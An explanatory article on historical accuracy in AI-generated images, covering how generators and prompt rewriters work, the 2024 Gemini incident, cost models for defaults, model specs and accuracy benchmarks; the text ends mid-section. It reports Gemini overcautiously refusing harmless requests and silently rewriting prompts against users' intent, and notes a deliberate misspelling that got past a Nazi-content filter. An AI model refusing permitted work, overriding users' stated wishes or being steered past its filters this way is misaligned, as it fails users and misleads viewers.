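# Historical accuracy in AI-generated depictions of past events and people

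## What it means to depict the past faithfully

Generative AI systems make pictures, films and speeches of people from the past, many of whom were never photographed or recorded. A user types "the signing of the Declaration of Independence" and a program returns a picture of a room full of men, with faces, coats and expressions. The historical fidelity of such a depiction is how closely it matches the surviving evidence and how well it makes clear what that evidence leaves open.

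A teacher preparing a lesson probably wants an accurate picture of the past. A novelist looking for a cover may prefer a striking scene to a correct one, and a theatre company may want the American founders shown as people of every background. All three might type the same request. This raises the question of when a generator should put the documented past ahead of inclusive casting, counterfactual play or artistic invention, and who may require it to. Any answer has to start from how the programs work, because they produce a picture of 1776 very differently from how a historian would.

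### From a request to a depiction

Many image generators are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to captioned pictures in small steps until only noise is left, then train a neural network to reverse the steps. To make a new picture, the program starts with a new sample of noise and gradually turns it into an image, guided by the user's prompt. MIT's *Generative Models of Images* uses pictures of birds to show that a different sample of noise produces a different bird. Likewise, a user who asks twice for a picture of a historic signing can expect two different sets of delegates.

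An image model learns patterns in training and recombines them. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023) gives the example of DALL·E 2, which could produce a picture of goldfish slurping Coca-Cola on a beach, although the three had very probably never appeared together in its training data. This ability is useful for invention, but it is hazardous for history because nothing in the procedure separates combinations that occurred from those that did not. Roland Meyer, who studies digital image cultures in Zurich, points out in inside-it.ch's *DSI Insights* (2026) that the training material mixes historical documents with stock photographs, advertisements and film stills, and that the models do not categorically distinguish sources from fictions. A costume drama can therefore influence the result as much as a portrait from life.

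Language models, which write the speeches and captions, have a related weakness. Developers first train them to produce text that resembles a large body of existing text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that this training leads to false statements even when every training text is true. The problem is worst with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Much of history consists of such facts, including who sat where and who arrived in which week. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. The researchers asked one model three times for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Later training could make models admit ignorance more often, but most tests give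 a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's score.

Many products use prompt rewriting, in which a language model edits or expands the user's request before the image model receives it, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, gives the example of a request for a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes more extensive rewriting in DALL-E 3, a model retired in March 2026. A six-word request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline became a paragraph with a setting sun, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Customers could not switch off the rewriting, and one of its stated aims was "more diverse" images. A diversity intervention is an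 instruction or tuning that makes a model vary the race and gender of the people it draws. This practice was at issue in 2024, when Google's Gemini produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

Developers rewrite prompts because it helps image models meet more of a prompt's requirements. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) reports that, on tests that call for reasoning, a rewriter raised the share of requirements one image model met from 37.7 to 50.8 percent. The gain was much smaller on prompts that only needed more detail, from 69.3 to 72.1 percent. Historical requests look more like the reasoning tests, because a phrase such as "the signing" implies a date, a room and a list of people without stating them. So the rewriter may well make the historical decisions, and the image model then draws them, including any mistakes.

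Some developers try to limit what the prompt rewriter does. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) sets the standard that rewriting should never produce a worse result than leaving the prompt alone. The published instruction for *Lens* (2026), another image model, forbids the rewriter to "invent hidden facts, backstory, or ambiguous details". A picture can't fully avoid such invention, because the image model has to draw details that a writer could leave out, such as the nose of the man holding the pen.

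Neither kind of model uses archives or other sources when generating unless developers add a step that retrieves them, as a few products now do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that brings live web search into image generation, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro can do the same. OpenAI limited the mode to paying subscribers at launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. Search helps, but it can return a film still as easily as a document.

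The safety filters described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) check the request, any uploaded image and the finished picture for sexual content, hate, violence, extremism and similar breaches of policy. They do not test for historical accuracy, and an anachronism such as a laptop in a scene set in 1776 would not breach these policies.

A label, if it survives, tells viewers only that a machine made a picture, not whether details such as the coats are accurate. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google. Since August 2026, Google has let users remove its own visible watermark, but the invisible one stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). In October it opened its detector to the public, though the tool cannot catch every AI fake (Constantin, 2026,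 *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*).

### The signing of the Declaration, graded

Content in a depiction is either documented in a source, inferred from sources, or invented. Almost any picture of a past event mixes these, and pictures of the signing of the Declaration of Independence are a good example.

The basic facts of the signing of the Declaration of Independence are documented. Harvard University's *Unsullied by Falsehood*, a series on myths about the Declaration, quotes the Continental Congress's journal for 2 August 1776, which records that the document, "being engrossed and compared at the table was signed". (Engrossed means copied out in a large, clear hand.) The parchment survives with 56 names on it. Some evidence of how the room looked also survives. The National Park Service's *How Was the Assembly Room Furnished in the 1700s?* cites a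 1748 receipt for baize table covers, and a carved frieze remains from the original woodwork.

Historians have to infer who was in the room when delegates signed the Declaration of Independence on 2 August 1776. Harvard's researchers count 49 signers that day and seven later, while the National Park Service counts 50 and six. Harvard's figure is partly an assumption, because the journals never mention George Taylor of Pennsylvania and the researchers include him only because they found no evidence that he was absent. The Park Service seats the northern colonies on the north side of the room but calls this arrangement conjectural. The silver inkstand it displays is a reproduction of the one the signers "most likely" used, according to the National Park Service's *Reproduction Syng Inkstand in the Assembly Room of Independence Hall*.

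The story that John Hancock boasted King George could read his signature without spectacles is invented. No contemporary evidence supports it, and Congress never sent the signed parchment of the Declaration of Independence to the king. A generated picture contains far more invented detail, including the expression on every face and the light from every window.

Documented does not mean true, however. Thomas Jefferson's own notes have the members signing on 4 July, and most historians think he misremembered, though a few still defend the earlier date. Benjamin Rush, another signer, recalled a "pensive and awful silence" in the room, but he wrote that in 1811, thirty-five years later. A picture of grave, silent men has a source, and a careful caption would give its date. (Heritage professionals keep a record of such choices, called paradata.)

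The Speaker's chair now displayed in the Assembly Room of Independence Hall dates from 1779, because the display combines the Congress of 1776 with the Constitutional Convention of 1787. A model trained on photographs of the room could easily show John Hancock sitting in that chair in 1776, three years before it was made.

### Five kinds of error

A depiction can show the wrong people. The German exhibition *Versäumte Bilder* ("missed pictures") used AI images to show women scientists in scenes that no photographer had captured. One was Elisabeth Schiemann, a botanist active in the resistance to Nazism. According to Meyer, the images of her as a young woman barely resemble the few surviving photographs and show a generic figure dancing happily through a Berlin street. Depictions of whole crowds can make the same error. Demographic factuality is how closely the race and gender of the people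 shown match those of the people who took part in the event.

An anachronism is an object, word, attitude or style placed in a period to which it does not belong. Anachronistic objects are relatively easy to spot. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) reports that an image generator put headphones into an eighteenth-century scene.

A picture can get every face and coat right and still show an event that never happened. One example would be a picture of all 56 signers of the Declaration of Independence gathered around one table. The historian John Hazelton confirmed in 1906 that they were never all in the same place at the same time.

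A depiction can represent a person's ideas fairly while inventing their speech. Social media clips show Karl Marx lecturing on surplus value and profit, although he died in 1883, twelve years before the Lumière brothers presented their film camera. Meyer notes that what he says in the clips largely follows his published work.

Misleading omission is the hardest kind of inaccuracy to detect, since everything visible may be correct. John Trumbull's painting of the Declaration of Independence hangs in the US Capitol and appears on the two-dollar bill. Trumbull scrupulously left out men for whom he could find or make no authoritative likeness. Emily Sneff, in another instalment of Harvard University's *Unsullied by Falsehood*, calculates that the painting includes only 31 of the 43 delegates present on the day it depicts. John Morton, who cast a critical vote for independence, is missing. A grandson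 of Samuel Adams wrote to Jefferson that he feared the painting would "obscure the history of the event".

### Records, fictions and photographs

Whether an inaccuracy counts as a fault depends on how someone presents the picture. Presenting it as a record invites viewers to believe that the past was as shown. Fiction and satire do not, and neither do counterfactual depictions, which deliberately show the past differently from how it was. For example, a nation's founder holding a smartphone would be a mistake in a textbook illustration but could be an intentional joke in a cartoon.

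Trumbull's painting falls between the two. It shows the presentation of the draft on 28 June, but many viewers take it for the signing. According to the Architect of the Capitol, the office that looks after the building, Trumbull decided in 1786 against a wholly accurate scene and aimed to preserve the founders' faces. He included men who were absent, and painted captured British flags on the wall because he believed such trophies were probably there. He had no portrait of Benjamin Harrison, so he painted Harrison's son. The work is defensible as a collection of likenesses but poor as a record of the event. The public has used it as a record for two centuries because the image circulated without an explanation of Trumbull's purpose. A generated picture can lose its context much faster, the first time somebody reposts it without the caption.

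Photographic style makes that loss more serious. A painting of the signing implies that a painter imagined or remembered it, whereas a picture with film grain and lens blur implies that a camera recorded a real scene, because that is how photographs are ordinarily made. Viewers who know that photography came decades after 1776 can reject that implication for the signing, but they can't reject it on the same grounds for a scene from the 1930s. The image models that De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tested leaned towards black and white for the decades from the 1910s to the 1950s without being told to, imitating the look of the period's real photographic record. A demonstration image for OpenAI's April 2026 model, reproduced in heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*, imitates a photobook of spontaneous street shots from 1970s New York. Such a picture need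 not contain a single anachronism to give the false impression that a photographer was there.

Photorealistic AI-generated images of the past can do damage even when they fool nobody, because viewers may learn to distrust anything that looks like a photograph. Some distrust is sensible, but it would extend to genuine photographs, which are a large part of the evidence for much of the twentieth century.

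### Who has a stake

Users have an interest in getting what they asked for, so a program fails them if it corrects a novelist's fantasy or invents details for a teacher. Learners are more vulnerable to errors because they want to find out what happened and can't yet spot the mistakes. Victims and their descendants have a different kind of claim, that the crimes not be trivialised. Meyer argues that commercial accounts do this when they mass-produce sentimental scenes of Nazi concentration camps as clickbait.

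Artists need room to invent. A rule against all unsupported content would have stopped Trumbull, and most history painting with him.

Everyone who will later rely on the archive also has an interest in faithful depiction. Meyer mainly worries that plausible fictions will displace authentic documents. He adds that a gap in the archive is itself a product of history, and that filling it with an attractive picture hides the question of how the gap arose. *Versäumte Bilder* was meant to make women in science visible, but critics replied that its synthetic pictures had made the real researchers invisible a second time.

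## Google Gemini in 2024 and the problem of what the user wants

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to Gemini, the chatbot it had previously called Bard, and let users request pictures of people. The results gave several of these groups reason to complain at the same time. The first complaints were about images of present-day people. A former Google employee wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist", and posted results for prompts such as "a Swedish woman" in which almost nobody was white. In *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Robertson describes how right-wing accounts took up the criticism, some alleging a conspiracy to avoid depicting white people, and began requesting images of historical groups.

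On 21 February a user posted Gemini's pictures of a "1943 German Solidier", which appeared to show Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniform. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* reported that the misspelling was deliberate, because Gemini's filters otherwise blocked pictures of Nazis. Other users posted pictures of Founding Fathers, Vikings and popes as people of colour. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that Elon Musk was among the critics who called Google "woke".

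The results varied a good deal. When Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers that day, Gemini returned almost exclusively white men. A request for "a US senator from the 1800s" produced what looked like three women of colour and an Asian American man, although the first woman did not serve in the Senate until 1922. Gemini's desktop version would not draw a German soldier of the Nazi period, but the mobile app produced a set of such images for one of Robertson's colleagues. Gemini drew Vikings for Robertson but would not draw them for another reporter.

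Some users said the problem went far beyond history. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* urged scepticism because the magazine could not replicate their results. This may prove little, since Gemini was refusing to generate any images when the magazine tested it on the Thursday morning.

Google had apologised the day before for "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions". On Thursday 22 February it suspended pictures of people altogether.

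### What Google stated and what outsiders inferred

A day after the pause, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the fullest official account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He blamed two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which produced the soldiers. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, so it refused harmless prompts.

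Raghavan also described how Gemini should have behaved. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want a range of people, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical context, should get an image that accurately reflects the prompt. Google did not guarantee this accuracy, though. In the same post, Raghavan called Gemini a "creativity and productivity tool" that may not always be reliable, and recommended Google Search for dependable information on current events and contested topics.

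Raghavan did not say whether the tuning changed the image model itself, the wording of users' prompts, or both. Outsiders mostly suspected the wording. Noahpinion's *This is not a good way to fight racism in America* states as fact that Google added text asking for "diverse" people to every image prompt. A more careful essay from the Australian Academy of the Humanities notes that OpenAI had already handled bias in DALL-E 2 by adding words such as "African" or "Asian" to prompts. It concedes that nobody outside Google can be certain Google did the same, but calls the pictures strong hints that it did. Gemini also introduced its nineteenth-century senators as "diverse", though Robertson had not asked for diversity. This is a further hint of a hidden rewrite, but a language model could also have written the line after seeing the pictures.

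If the outsiders are right, a request for a German soldier from 1943 goes wrong as follows. The input filter checks for Nazi content but misses it because of the spelling. A language model then adds its usual request for varied ethnicities and genders, since its instruction has no exception for prompts that specify a date. Imagen 2, the image model underneath Gemini, combines the uniform with the faces. Any check on the finished picture would look for violence or sexual content and find none. No single component malfunctions, but the instruction to vary people is too broad, so it improves pictures of dog walkers and can also make pictures of the Wehrmacht badly inaccurate.

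The cause of the refusals is harder to trace. Noahpinion reports that Gemini declined explicit requests for white people on the grounds that such images would perpetuate "harmful stereotypes". The education blogger Joanne Jacobs quotes it offering "diverse families" in response to a request for a European family. Both answers break the rule that Raghavan gave for specific prompts. His phrase "over time" suggests that the caution grew during tuning, but Google gave no more detail.

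Accounts differ on why nobody at Google caught this before launch. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, suspected that the engineers had too few resources for a delicate job. *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) quotes former employees who blamed a corporate culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion above excellence. Their testimony could explain why colleagues kept quiet about odd results. It is weaker evidence that anyone wanted images of Black Nazis, since such images would not advance inclusion. On either explanation, a modest set of historical test prompts would have exposed the problem within minutes. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned.

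### The case for varying the people in a picture

Google had a real problem to solve, because image generators often reproduced racial and gender stereotypes. One study of earlier generators, cited in the Australian Academy of the Humanities essay, found that DALL-E 2 drew white men 97 percent of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director". If each picture were independent, about 89 percent of four-picture batches would show only white men. Robertson recalls a Washington Post investigation in which "a productive person" yielded only white people, nearly all of them men, while "a person at social services" yielded only people who appeared to be of colour. According to Popular Science, DALL-E in 2022 drew every builder as a man and every flight attendant as a woman.

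Such results exaggerate the patterns in the training pictures. Suppose 60 percent of a real group is white. Four members chosen at random would all be white only about 13 percent of the time, but a generator that always draws the most typical member will show four white people every time. Correcting this makes the pictures more accurate. Robertson similarly notes that the prompt "an American woman" has no single right answer, and that the difficulty is representing a diverse population in a handful of invented portraits.

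The same reasoning condemns the senators. If the aim is to match the group that the prompt names, the US Senate of the 1800s calls for a very different set of faces from the United States of 2024. Varied casts and historical fidelity only conflict when a developer uses the present population, or an ideal one, as the standard for every period. (They do conflict in practice, because current methods for increasing diversity tend to cost accuracy, as later tests have measured.)

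Much of the public complaint about Gemini came from people hostile to diversity programmes in general, and the Australian Academy of the Humanities essay interprets it as a symptom of white anxiety. But the best version of the accuracy complaint doesn't depend on opposition to diversity. Robertson argues that the invented senators erase a real history of race and gender discrimination. Jacobs imagines a student who relies on looking things up and wonders why there is so much talk of oppression if most of the Founders were Black, Asian, Native American or female. Pictures meant to include excluded groups can hide the fact that those groups were excluded. The incident remained a political issue long afterwards, and a US government order later cited it.

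Some of the examples that critics posted were worse than others. Jacobs notes that the Washington Post defended the Black pope because the next pope could be African, and said that some Vikings could have been Black. The defence of the pope is reasonable if the prompt gave no date, because "a pope" can refer to a future one, but not if the prompt asked for "the pope who crowned Charlemagne". The Vikings are harder to defend, since the possibility that some were Black doesn't justify drawing a whole crew as Black.

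### Accurate fakes

Google has since restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people and now advertises the accuracy of its image models. In *Nano Banana 2*, Google recommends Nano Banana Pro, an image model from November 2025, for tasks "requiring maximum factual accuracy". The faster Nano Banana 2 model, released in 2026, can use image search while generating images.

Journalists' tests suggest that Gemini now recognizes historical context far better than it did in 2024. TechYes' *Googles nano banana pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* reports on prompts that described scenes from the 11 September attacks and the Kennedy assassination without naming either. Nano Banana Pro identified the events, printed the dates along the bottom, and added film grain and period clothes and cars without being asked. When a request for a "second shooter" produced a man with a camera, the reporters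 typed "replace camera with rifle" and the model did so. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked the same model to illustrate 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025, and it illustrated all 30 on the first attempt.

Neither test examined the race of people in historical scenes, so they can't show whether a request for a senator from the 1800s now returns white men. They do show that an image can get the period right and still be false, and that the accurate cars and clothes make the invented gunman more convincing.

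Chris Gilliard (2024), in *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis*, raised this difficulty within weeks of the pause, asking whether there is a right way for Google's AI to create fake images of Nazis. His dry answer is that Google apparently thinks so. The company apologised for the wrong faces, which implies that a picture of invented white soldiers in correct uniforms would have been satisfactory. For some purposes it would be, since textbooks have long used drawings of typical soldiers and a film director may need a costume reference. But viewers could at least tell from the absurdity of the 1943 picture that it was false. A corrected picture lacks that clue, so improving demographic factuality makes it more important to say that the picture is invented. Whether a realistic picture of a Nazi soldier is acceptable at all depends on its intended use, which often isn't clear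 from the prompt.

### One prompt, five purposes

Consider the prompt "the signers of the Declaration of Independence", sent by five different users.

If a teacher wants a picture of the signing of the Declaration of Independence for a school slide, it should show about fifty white men in the clothing of 1776, because the 56 signers were never all in one room. It should look like a painting or drawing, since a photographic style would suggest that someone photographed the event. The faces will still be wrong unless the program works from surviving portraits, so the teacher also needs a caption identifying which parts are guesses. For many lessons, an old portrait would be better than any generated image.

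A theatre company might want a poster for a historical production with actors of every background. The faces should match the cast, so a row of white men would misrepresent the show. The director has set aside historical accuracy in casting but may still want it in the coats, wigs and quill pens, so a program that treated "fiction" as permission to invent everything could also get the poster wrong.

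The third user is writing an alternate history in which Congress admitted women in 1775. This takes more knowledge of the record than one might expect, because readers can enjoy a counterfactual depiction only if they can tell which detail the author changed. The rest of the scene therefore has to stay close to the evidence. If the program also adds a Victorian gas lamp, readers can't tell whether the lamp is deliberate or a mistake.

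A cartoonist might want a picture of the delegates scrolling past the text of the Declaration to click "accept". The anachronism is the joke, so a note explaining that computers came later would be useless. Recognisable faces help because viewers need to know who is being satirised. The screen in John Hancock's hand will probably stop anyone from mistaking the picture for a historical record, even if it circulates without the cartoonist's name. Viewers don't have such an obvious clue when satire relies on subtler changes.

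The fifth user gives no purpose, so the program can only infer it from the wording. "The signers" refers to 56 particular men whose names survive on the parchment. "A US senator from the 1800s" refers to an unnamed member of a group with known limits, and "someone walking a dog" refers to nobody in particular. The more precisely the words identify real people, the stronger the evidence that the user wants those people depicted. The evidence is not conclusive, because the playwright and the cartoonist might well have typed the same six or seven words and planned to explain later.

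### The cost of a wrong guess

A developer who chooses a default for the fifth user is guessing what people want. Let *p* be the share of users sending a prompt who want the documented cast. Let *A* be the harm when one of them gets an invented cast, and *B* the harm when someone who wanted an invented cast gets the documented one. A program that always draws the documented cast has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *B* per request. One that always varies the cast has an expected harm of *p* × *A*. Asking first takes a little of every user's time, a harm of say 0.5, but avoids both errors if the user answers clearly.

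The numbers below are illustrative. In most rows *A* is ten times *B* because a disappointed playwright sees the problem at once and can type another prompt, whereas a misled student may not notice it and may pass the picture on to people who never saw the prompt.

| Request for the signers | *p* | *A* | *B* | Documented cast | Varied cast | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purpose given | 0.70 | 10 | 1 | 0.30 | 7.00 | 0.50 |
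| "for a slide in my history class" | 0.98 | 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 9.80 | 0.50 |
| "played by a modern, mixed cast" | 0.02 | 10 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| "for our school play's poster" | 0.50 | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

For the bare prompt, the documented cast is the best choice, and it remains better than a varied cast as long as *p* is above *B* / (*A* + *B*), which here is 1/11, or about 9 percent. A sceptic could object that *B* is too low, because people who rarely see themselves in pictures of the past are harmed in a way that another prompt doesn't undo. Raising *B* to 5 moves the threshold to 33 percent, so the documented cast is still better unless more than two thirds of people who ask for "the signers" want someone else. "Someone walking a dog" has no documented cast, so *p* is close to zero and Google's original default is the better choice.

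Asking the user is best for the school play, where the prompt doesn't settle what the user wants and a wrong guess in either direction could mean reprinting the poster. It would also be best for the bare prompt if *p* were between 5 and 50 percent. Asking is more useful the harder it is to start again, so it makes more sense before a ten-minute film than before a single picture. For single pictures, a program can often draw two labelled versions in the time it takes the user to answer.

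Labelling addresses a different part of the problem, which is that even the documented cast has invented faces that a teacher may take for likenesses. If this mistake does a harm of 1 to each user who wants the record, it adds 0.7 to the average request. If a short note reduces that harm to 0.2 but adds 0.1 in clutter for everyone, the total falls from 0.7 to 0.24. Labels come off when people repost pictures, but on these figures the note is still worthwhile if it works in more than about 18 percent of cases. A note doesn't make up for the wrong default, however. If it cut the harm of a varied cast from 10 to 3, the average for the bare prompt would still be 2.2, several times higher than for drawing the right people.

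These calculations treat all users alike, but a developer does not have to. A company can assume a high *p* if it sells image software to schools and a low *p* if it sells to game studios. A general chatbot is the hardest case because all kinds of users send it the same prompt.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed asking clarifying questions "when necessary" among the defaults of the first version. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a model that can't tell what somebody wants should "provide a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. It should also assume that users resemble "an average, reasonable human being" and spare them trivial questions. Applied to the signers, these rules give nearly the same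 result as the cost comparison. The model would draw the documented men, say that it had done so, and offer to change the cast.

The rules also differ in how easily a user can set them aside. A user or developer can override a "guideline" through context alone. In OpenAI's example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. A "user-level" default gives way only to an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists creativity and clarifying questions as guidelines in the February 2025 version, but avoiding factual errors as a user-level default. On that ranking, accuracy should apply unless the theatre company says explicitly that it wants a different cast.

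OpenAI does not always put facts first, though. The October 2025 document marks a plain "no" as a violation when a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, because a child may be listening. The approved answer is that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't. A program that applied the same tact to national legends could leave the story of John Hancock's boast about the king's spectacles uncorrected.

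OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include a request to show all 56 signers of the Declaration of Independence together on 4 July. The October revision made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the Model Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) summarises this as grasping what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. That would rule out depicting the founding in a more flattering light because a user seems patriotic, or with more diversity because a user seems progressive.

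*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Gemini's hidden diversity intervention did this, if outsiders have described it correctly. A program that silently replaced the theatre company's cast with white men would do it too. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The bare request for the signers may be a difficult case, since there are good reasons both to make a confident guess and to ask the user. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

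Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, is free for anyone to reuse. Its most useful idea for fiction is the "performative assertion", a statement that a model makes while arguing as devil's advocate or playing a character. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, contrasts this with lying and compares it to the board game Diplomacy, whose players have agreed that they may deceive one another. The idea extends to pictures. A cartoonist and a chatbot can both know that the signers never clicked "accept", so neither deceives the other. But the exemption depends on that shared knowledge, and someone who later receives the picture without the conversation has not agreed to the pretence.

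## Tests of how accurately image generators show the past

Rules like OpenAI's say how a model should treat requests about the past, but they don't show what image generators actually draw. Researchers began to measure that in 2024, the year of Google's pause. The generators they tested are old by the standards of December 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to current products. The methods are still useful, because anyone who wants to require accuracy has to decide what counts as an error and how to find it.

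### Who took part

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DoFaiR, a benchmark for measuring demographic factuality. The language model GPT-4o named famous events for each combination of a period since 1700, a part of the world and a majority race or gender, with three groups of participants per event. GPT-4o then wrote search queries about each group, and a program used them to collect passages from Wikipedia. GPT-4o used these passages to name the dominant race or gender in each group, list every race or gender present, and cite its evidence. The team removed entries without evidence and balanced the regions, which left 756 groups, 600 for race and 156 for gender. Two student volunteers checked 130 of them and judged about 93 percent of the labels correct.

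The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures showing the faces of each group. They had to leave out Gemini because Google had disabled its pictures of people. The FairFace classifier found the faces and sorted them into seven races and two genders. The team then repeated the requests with two versions of a diversity intervention. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and the other added that anyone could belong to the group irrespective of skin colour.

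Their main accuracy score counts the groups that a picture correctly shows or correctly leaves out:

*accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly absent) / all possible groups*

A separate score, the diversity divergence, measures how many groups too many the picture contains:

*divergence = (groups shown − groups in the record) / all possible groups*

Suppose a picture of the signers of the Declaration of Independence contains white, Black and East Asian men. The record has only white men. The picture is right about one group that it shows and four that it leaves out, so its accuracy is 5/7, or 71 percent. Its divergence is 2/7, or 29 percent. These formulas are lenient. A picture in which every signer was Black would also score 71 percent for accuracy, and its divergence would be zero, because it shows one group and the record has one. (Two further scores apply the accuracy formula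 to the most common group alone and combine wrongly added and missing groups in a standard measure, F1.)

Wan and colleagues report that the interventions raised divergence from real diversity levels by 181.66 percent and cut factual accuracy by 11.03 percent. Both are relative changes. The 181.66 percent is the mean of four increases for DALL-E 3. Its racial divergence rose from 19 percent to 28 or 31 percent, depending on the wording of the intervention, an increase of 50 or 63 percent. Its gender divergence rose from 5 to 21 percent under both wordings, an increase of more than 300 percent. The mean is high mainly because gender divergence started at only 5 percent. DALL-E 3 went from about 1.3 surplus racial groups per image to about 2.1.

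The 11.03 percent figure equals the drop in only one of the four comparisons, where gender accuracy fell from 78.36 to 69.72 percent. The four drops average 11.4 percent, or about eight percentage points, so the conclusion still holds. The published results also give DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion identical gender scores on all four measures under the "diverse groups" wording, which is probably a copying error.

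The interventions made 54.7 percent of the race cases more diverse. Accuracy fell in 63.8 percent of those cases but not in the rest. Diversity can increase without reducing accuracy because many real groups were mixed, and the participants in DoFaiR's events belonged to 2.3 racial groups on average.

DALL-E 3 was also inaccurate without any added instruction. Its built-in prompt rewriting, which was partly meant to make images more diverse, may explain some of this. If so, the study's baseline already included some intervention. But Stable Diffusion 2.0 had no such rewriter and was about as inaccurate on race, so rewriting can't be the whole cause.

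### Putting the facts into the prompt

The remedy that Wan and colleagues propose, fact-augmented intervention, keeps the call for diversity and adds historical facts to it. For the signing of the Declaration of Independence, it would work like this:

1. The program starts with a request for the faces of representative delegates at the signing, "from diverse racial groups".
2. A language model writes search queries about the delegates, including one for each racial group: were there any Black delegates, any East Asian delegates, and so on.
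3. The program searches Wikipedia and keeps the most relevant passages.
4. A language model reads the passages, works out the racial make-up of the delegates, and turns it into an instruction for an image model, in this case that all the delegates should be white.
5. The program adds this instruction to the original request, and DALL-E 3 draws the picture.

In a simpler version, the language model writes the instruction without the search. Either way, DALL-E 3 receives a prompt with contradictory instructions to show diverse groups and to show only white men. The table gives the results for race under the "diverse groups" wording.

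| Prompt given to DALL-E 3 | Most common race, accuracy (%) | Races present, accuracy (%) | Divergence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.38 | 64.90 | 18.98 |
| Intervention | 72.29 | 56.63 | 28.44 |
| Intervention and "think step by step" | 77.94 | 64.81 | 21.08 |
| Intervention and facts from memory | 80.03 | 66.09 | 21.95 |
| Intervention and facts from Wikipedia | 78.18 | 68.55 | 14.95 |

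The retrieved facts more than made up for the loss of racial accuracy. Telling the language model to think step by step, without pointing it towards the facts, only returned DALL-E 3 to its original level. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the diversity instruction, which could lead the language model to plan a more diverse image even when it had identified the participants in an event as all men.

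The test is biased in favour of the remedy, though, because the researchers retrieved the added facts from Wikipedia with the same kind of queries that had produced the answer key. An error in Wikipedia could therefore appear in both and be marked correct. For gender, the retrieved facts did little more than restore the original accuracy. The longer prompts also degraded Stable Diffusion's pictures, distorting faces so that the classifier struggled to detect them. Even with the facts in the prompt, DALL-E 3 got about three in ten of the judgements about racial groups wrong.

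### Engravings and electric irons

DoFaiR covers only race and gender, so it would not penalise a picture that showed the right delegates with a laptop on the table. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tested for such anachronisms in *Synthetic History*. They chose 100 everyday activities, such as listening to music or ploughing a field, and ten periods: each century from the seventeenth to the twenty-first, and five decades of the twentieth. Three openly available models, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX.1 Schnell, each generated ten pictures of every combination, for a total of 30,000.

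The prompts did not mention a style, so any consistent style was the model's default. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise styles such as engraving, painting and photography, then measured what share of each model's pictures for a period had the most common style. For the seventeenth century, 93 percent of SDXL's pictures were engravings, while 88 percent of FLUX.1's were paintings. When the researchers asked SDXL for photorealistic images and told it to avoid black and white, 83 percent of its seventeenth-century pictures were still engravings. For the 1910s, the same request mostly replaced monochrome pictures with paintings instead of colour photographs. The researchers argue that such defaults reinforce stereotypes of how a period should look.

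To find anachronisms, the researchers had GPT-4o list objects that might wrongly appear in each scene and write a yes-or-no question about each. Three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, then looked at the images and decided by majority vote. Two scores summarise the results for each kind of object:

*frequency = pictures containing the object / all the model's pictures for that period*

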